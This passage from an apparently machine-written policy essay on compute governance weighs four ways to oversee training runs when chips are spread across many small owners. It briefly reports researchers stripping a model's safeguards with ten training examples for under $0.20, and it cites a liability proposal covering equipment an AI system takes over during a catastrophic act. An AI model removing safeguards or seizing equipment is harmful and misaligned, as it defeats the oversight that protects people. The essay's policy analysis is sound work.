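1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14 percent

If 1,000 independent owners know, it is:

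1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99 percent

The real difference would be smaller. People who join a secret run for political reasons are unlikely to report one another, and the organizer could lie to them about the run's size.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access can also make oversight worse, because people who can't get legal access may turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers or models they run at home. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes expects governments to be able to monitor more if they offer subsidized cloud access that they can audit, but prefers letting models spread widely and building the checks into chips.

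The smuggling evidence that Gomes cites shows that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that they would accept chips with built-in checks. Gomes also acknowledges that the chips already in use are a problem. Some dangerous changes to models use far too little compute for any compute rule to catch. In one experiment Gomes describes, researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

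Buterin, whose proposed weekly signatures would apply to everyone equally, reaches a similar position from a different premise. He argues in *d/acc* that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rules they pass.

### Five criteria and 1,000 owners

A design that claims to serve both goals has to answer several questions:

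- How widely does it spread ownership, and do the owners also decide what the chips do?
- Which training runs can officials see, and how early?
- What do small owners have to disclose?
- What stops the overseers from abusing their position?
- How much does it cost, and who pays?

The answers are easier to compare using a hypothetical group of 1,000 owners, including university departments, clinics, startups and hobbyists, who each have ten H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices, each holding is worth about $250,000 and all of them together $250 million. The combined 10,000 H100-equivalents are less than 1 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

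One owner working alone at half of peak speed would need about 64 years to reach the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If all 1,000 put their chips in a single cluster, they would get there in 23 days:

5.6 million chip-hours ÷ 10,000 chips = 560 hours

If the owners left their chips where they were and connected them over the internet, the training run would take about 52 days at the speed Covenant-72B's participants achieved. Ideally, officials would leave the owners alone if they never worked together, and would learn of the run if they combined their chips, whether openly or in secret.

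### Many owners in a few buildings

Europe is trying a version of this design on a large scale. EuroHPC, through which the EU and European governments jointly fund supercomputers, is selecting groups of companies to build seven "AI gigafactories". The sizes in the table come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

| | Medium gigafactories | Large gigafactories |
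|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Maximum EU contribution to each | €500 million | €1 billion |

After expansion, the seven gigafactories would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than xAI's two Colossus clusters had at the end of 2025, and about 1 percent of the world's estimated stock at the end of 2026. Each gigafactory will probably cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and the expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Eighteen EU countries have joined the purchase, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*.

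The gigafactories will spread access more than ownership. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets EuroHPC contribute by owning part of the machines for at least five years or by buying a guaranteed amount of computing time. The tender uses the second method, so private consortia will own the hardware. The EU will pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match that contribution.

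Each government receives computing time in proportion to what it pays. Member states will decide how to use their own shares, according to EuroHPC JU's FAQ. The EU's share will be free for public bodies and for small companies' own innovation projects. The EU can also give time to competitively selected projects that develop open frontier models.

Every gigafactory must screen all its end users, including those who rent through a cloud company that has rented part of the building. A public governance body, with members from the European Commission and the funding governments, must approve any change in the gigafactory's ultimate ownership and any access for foreign organizations that might raise security concerns. These checks mainly address foreign influence, so a European startup could pass them while training a dangerous model, although the AI Act would still apply to it.

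Control could also end up with the companies that Europe wants to depend on less. In a March letter, the European AI association EAIF (2026) objected to giving publicly funded capacity to the largest cloud providers, whose dominance the project is meant to counterbalance. The July tender still lets such companies become major customers and run their part of the capacity themselves.

The US National AI Research Resource shares machines that stay with their existing owners. The National Science Foundation (NSF) reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024 and has over 25 private partners. Fourteen federal agencies back it, according to an earlier NSF announcement. A new operations center at the San Diego Supercomputer Center will coordinate the providers and run a national portal for researchers. Bruch (2026) gives the center's budget as $35 million over five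 years. That would buy only about 1,400 H100s, so the center will mainly share hardware that others own. It can learn which projects use the machines it allocates, but a university can still train whatever it likes on its own cluster.

Neither program makes small owners joint owners of a cluster. The 1,000 owners in the example could do that by forming a cooperative and putting their chips in one hall, the arrangement Kryś and colleagues marked with a question mark in their grid. The hall's operator would know every owner and see the machines draw about 13 megawatts before cooling. If the cooperative also scheduled the work, it would know who had booked which chips. A run that reached the EU threshold in 23 days would occupy every member's hardware throughout, so the members would probably hear about it before it began.

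Inspectors could check the whole cooperative in one visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. That makes the cooperative the easiest of the four designs to start using now.

The operator, the electricity company or a court could stop a dangerous run within hours. They could stop all the members' other work just as quickly, and the hardware could still be seized in one place, however many people own it. Using three halls in different countries would protect the members from any one government, but inspectors would then need permission from three governments. Wasil and colleagues treat methods that need a state's permission as a separate category for this reason. The EU's plans for gigafactories with sites in several countries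 would give owners only part of this protection, because one consortium would still run all the sites.

The design fails if each member controls its own servers inside the hall. The operator would then see only electricity use and network traffic, and one member could secretly rent its servers to someone the others would have refused. The design also doesn't suit a clinic that wants its own chips so that patient records never leave the building.

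### Duties that begin when owners combine their chips

The second design exempts small clusters that their owners use independently. Owners could keep their chips wherever they liked, and only the organizer of a joint run above a threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, would have to report it. Each owner's only duty would be to ask the organizer for proof of the report before connecting.

Several existing and proposed rules have part of this structure. The European Commission usually holds a consortium's coordinator responsible for its model, and the November 2026 export rule counts linked data centers together. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues comes closest. Under it, the 1,000 owners' chips, which are below the limit when held separately, would count as one cluster of 10,000 as soon as the owners connected them. The treaty would ban their run, but a milder law could require only that the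 organizer report it.

Someone could still try to stay just under several limits at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a developer that secretly uses some declared chips and also has a few undeclared ones. Each violation might be too small to count, but together they would matter. The report suggests setting each limit at half the amount that would cause concern.

If the 1,000 owners worked separately, officials would know nothing about them, as the law intended. If they combined their chips openly, the regulator would receive a list of participants and the expected size of the run, and could order the organizer to stop. If the organizer refused, officials would have to contact the owners one by one, perhaps in several countries. Disconnecting half of them would only double the time the run needed.

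If the owners combined their chips in secret, the regulator would depend on someone revealing it. A reporting duty would do little against hidden runs like those Rahman modeled, though participants who failed to report them would be committing an offense.

Legislators would also have trouble defining a joint run. A definition based on fast connections between machines would miss those that only generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, while one based on contributing to the same model might include a student who ran a few tests for a friend. A minimum contribution, such as 1,000 chip-hours, would exclude the student, but also a larger group whose members each contributed slightly less.

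The burden on small owners would be very low, and there would be no list of owners for a government to misuse. The main danger is that a future government could lower the threshold until everyone had to report. Legislators could make this harder by writing a minimum threshold into the law, but they would then have less freedom to respond when smaller runs became dangerous.

Liability could cover some of what the threshold missed without requiring registration. Buterin suggests extending it to the owners or operators of equipment that an AI system takes over while doing something catastrophic. The clinic in the example would then have good reason to secure its server, but it might find insurance much harder to afford than a cloud company would.

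### Checks at the factory and the first sale

A third design would concentrate oversight at chip factories, because there are far fewer of them than chip owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a full chip registry that starts at manufacture, under an international body modeled on organizations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. A lighter version could record each chip's first user but not its later owners.

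Aarne and Petrie describe how rival countries could oversee production of their guarantee processors. Factory machines might be locked to one approved design, and each change would need permission from a representative of an international body. People from each major bloc would watch production on site. An organization other than the manufacturer would test the finished processors. Customers would receive devices from randomly mixed batches, so someone who tampered with one batch couldn't arrange to buy all of it.

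Inspectors would also take a small random sample of devices apart. If they examined one in a thousand and somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

Discovery would be almost certain with 10,000 altered devices, but the chance would be only about 1 percent with ten. The method therefore suits a government worried about a large secret cluster. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but think this would probably not prevent oversight of the most powerful models.

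In the example, the sellers' records would at first list all 1,000 owners. If a fifth of the chips changed hands privately each year, the records would be right about only 41 percent of them after four years:

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

Officials would have no reason to learn about a joint run, whether open or secret, and they could not stop one unless the chips had built-in limits. A manufacturer could refuse to sell the owners more chips or update their firmware, which might matter to a startup planning to expand but would not interrupt a 52-day run.

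Later owners would have a great deal of privacy but would depend on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. If Nvidia decided that selling ten chips to a clinic was too much trouble, a policy meant to protect small owners could leave them with used hardware or nothing.

To reduce dependence on one country, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor for every chip. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. In their example, security costs rise from 5 to 10 percent, which would add about $12,500 to the price of ten H100s. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules by itself. But either could make its processor disagree on purpose, so each might be able to disable the clinic's chips or openly threaten to.

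### Dividing the records among several overseers

The fourth design would collect more information but prevent any one body from reading all of it. Three independent bodies could, for example, add up the owners' chips without learning how many each one had. A standard method called secret sharing works like this:

1. An owner with ten chips chooses three numbers that add up to ten, such as 57, −80 and 33. Two of the numbers are random.
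2. The owner sends a different number to each body.
3. Each body adds up the numbers it has received from all 1,000 owners and publishes the result.
4. The three results add up to 10,000.

The bodies could use the same method to add up the chip-hours that owners contributed to each training run. If a run's total crossed a threshold, they could combine their records to identify the participants. If each body had a 5 percent chance of misusing its part of the record in a given year, and the bodies were independent, the chance that all three would do so would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Three agencies that answer to the same president would provide much less protection.

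Secret sharing protects honest reports but doesn't show whether a report is honest. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could do that in principle. An owner might prove that its chips had not worked on a forbidden run without disclosing what they had done. But Ansari cites Shavit's view that these proofs are too inefficient for large training runs. Shavit would therefore test the records on machines that both sides trust.

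One decentralized network already requires small suppliers to prove what state their machines are in. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes this system, from Manifold Labs, which uses hardware security features to provide the proof and encrypts the work so that customers don't have to trust the machines' owners. The encryption protects privacy but makes whistleblowing harder, because an owner might not be able to tell whether their chips were serving a hospital or helping to train a dangerous model.

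*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a list of owners is less sensitive than a record of what their chips are doing. It considers the risk that an enemy might use the list to choose military targets, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A more ordinary worry for small owners is that burglars could use a leaked list to find houses and offices containing $250,000 worth of chips.

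The bodies could also share control of the rules built into chips. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring a set number of stakeholders to sign each update, but they point out that an update could change who approves later ones. A temporary majority could therefore give itself permanent control, unless the original rules prevented this.

If the 1,000 owners combined their chips openly, each body would hold part of the information, and together they could identify everyone involved. A government could then order the owners to stop, but one body could delay the order by refusing to cooperate. If the owners never declared their chips, the bodies would have nothing to combine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. For scattered chips, the weakest part is probably the search for undeclared ones, which better cryptography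 would not improve.

Running three bodies would also be expensive for a small group. If each body employed ten people at $200,000 a year each, the total would be $6 million a year, which is $6,000 per owner in a group of 1,000 and $60 per owner in a group of 100,000.

### Combining the designs

| Design | Who would know about an open joint run | Who could stop it | Main way it fails | What it gives up |
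|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many owners in a few buildings | The hall's operator and the other members | The operator, the electricity company or a court | Hidden work on members' own servers | Protection from seizure |
| Duties when owners combine chips | The regulator | The organizer, or the owners one by one | Owners who combine chips in secret | Advance knowledge of who has chips |
| Checks at the factory and first sale | Nobody with a duty to act | Nobody, unless the chips have built-in limits | Private resale and older chips | Independence from a few manufacturers |
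| Divided records | Several bodies together | A government, once the bodies agree | Undeclared chips | Speed and simplicity |

The last three designs would work better together. Sellers could record each chip's first user and divide that record among independent bodies. Owners would have no further duties until they joined a large run. People willing to use a shared building could avoid most of the paperwork.

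Random visits could help with secret runs. Suppose that the 1,000 owners in the example are hiding among 100,000 small owners who follow the rules. Inspectors who visited 300 owners at random would have about a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one participant:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

At $5,000 a visit, that would cost $1.5 million, while all the owners' chips would be worth $25 billion. The method could work even if ownership became far more dispersed. If a policy divided the 14 million H100-equivalents that the five largest owners held at the end of 2025 into holdings of ten, there would be 1.4 million small owners. Inspectors would then need about 4,200 visits, costing $21 million, to have the same chance of reaching one of the 1,000.

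Inspectors would still have to recognize a participant when they reached one, and no product yet keeps tamper-proof records of a run divided among many machines. They would also need a legal right to enter small offices and homes without warning, and many people who want to own their chips would object to that more than to being on a register.
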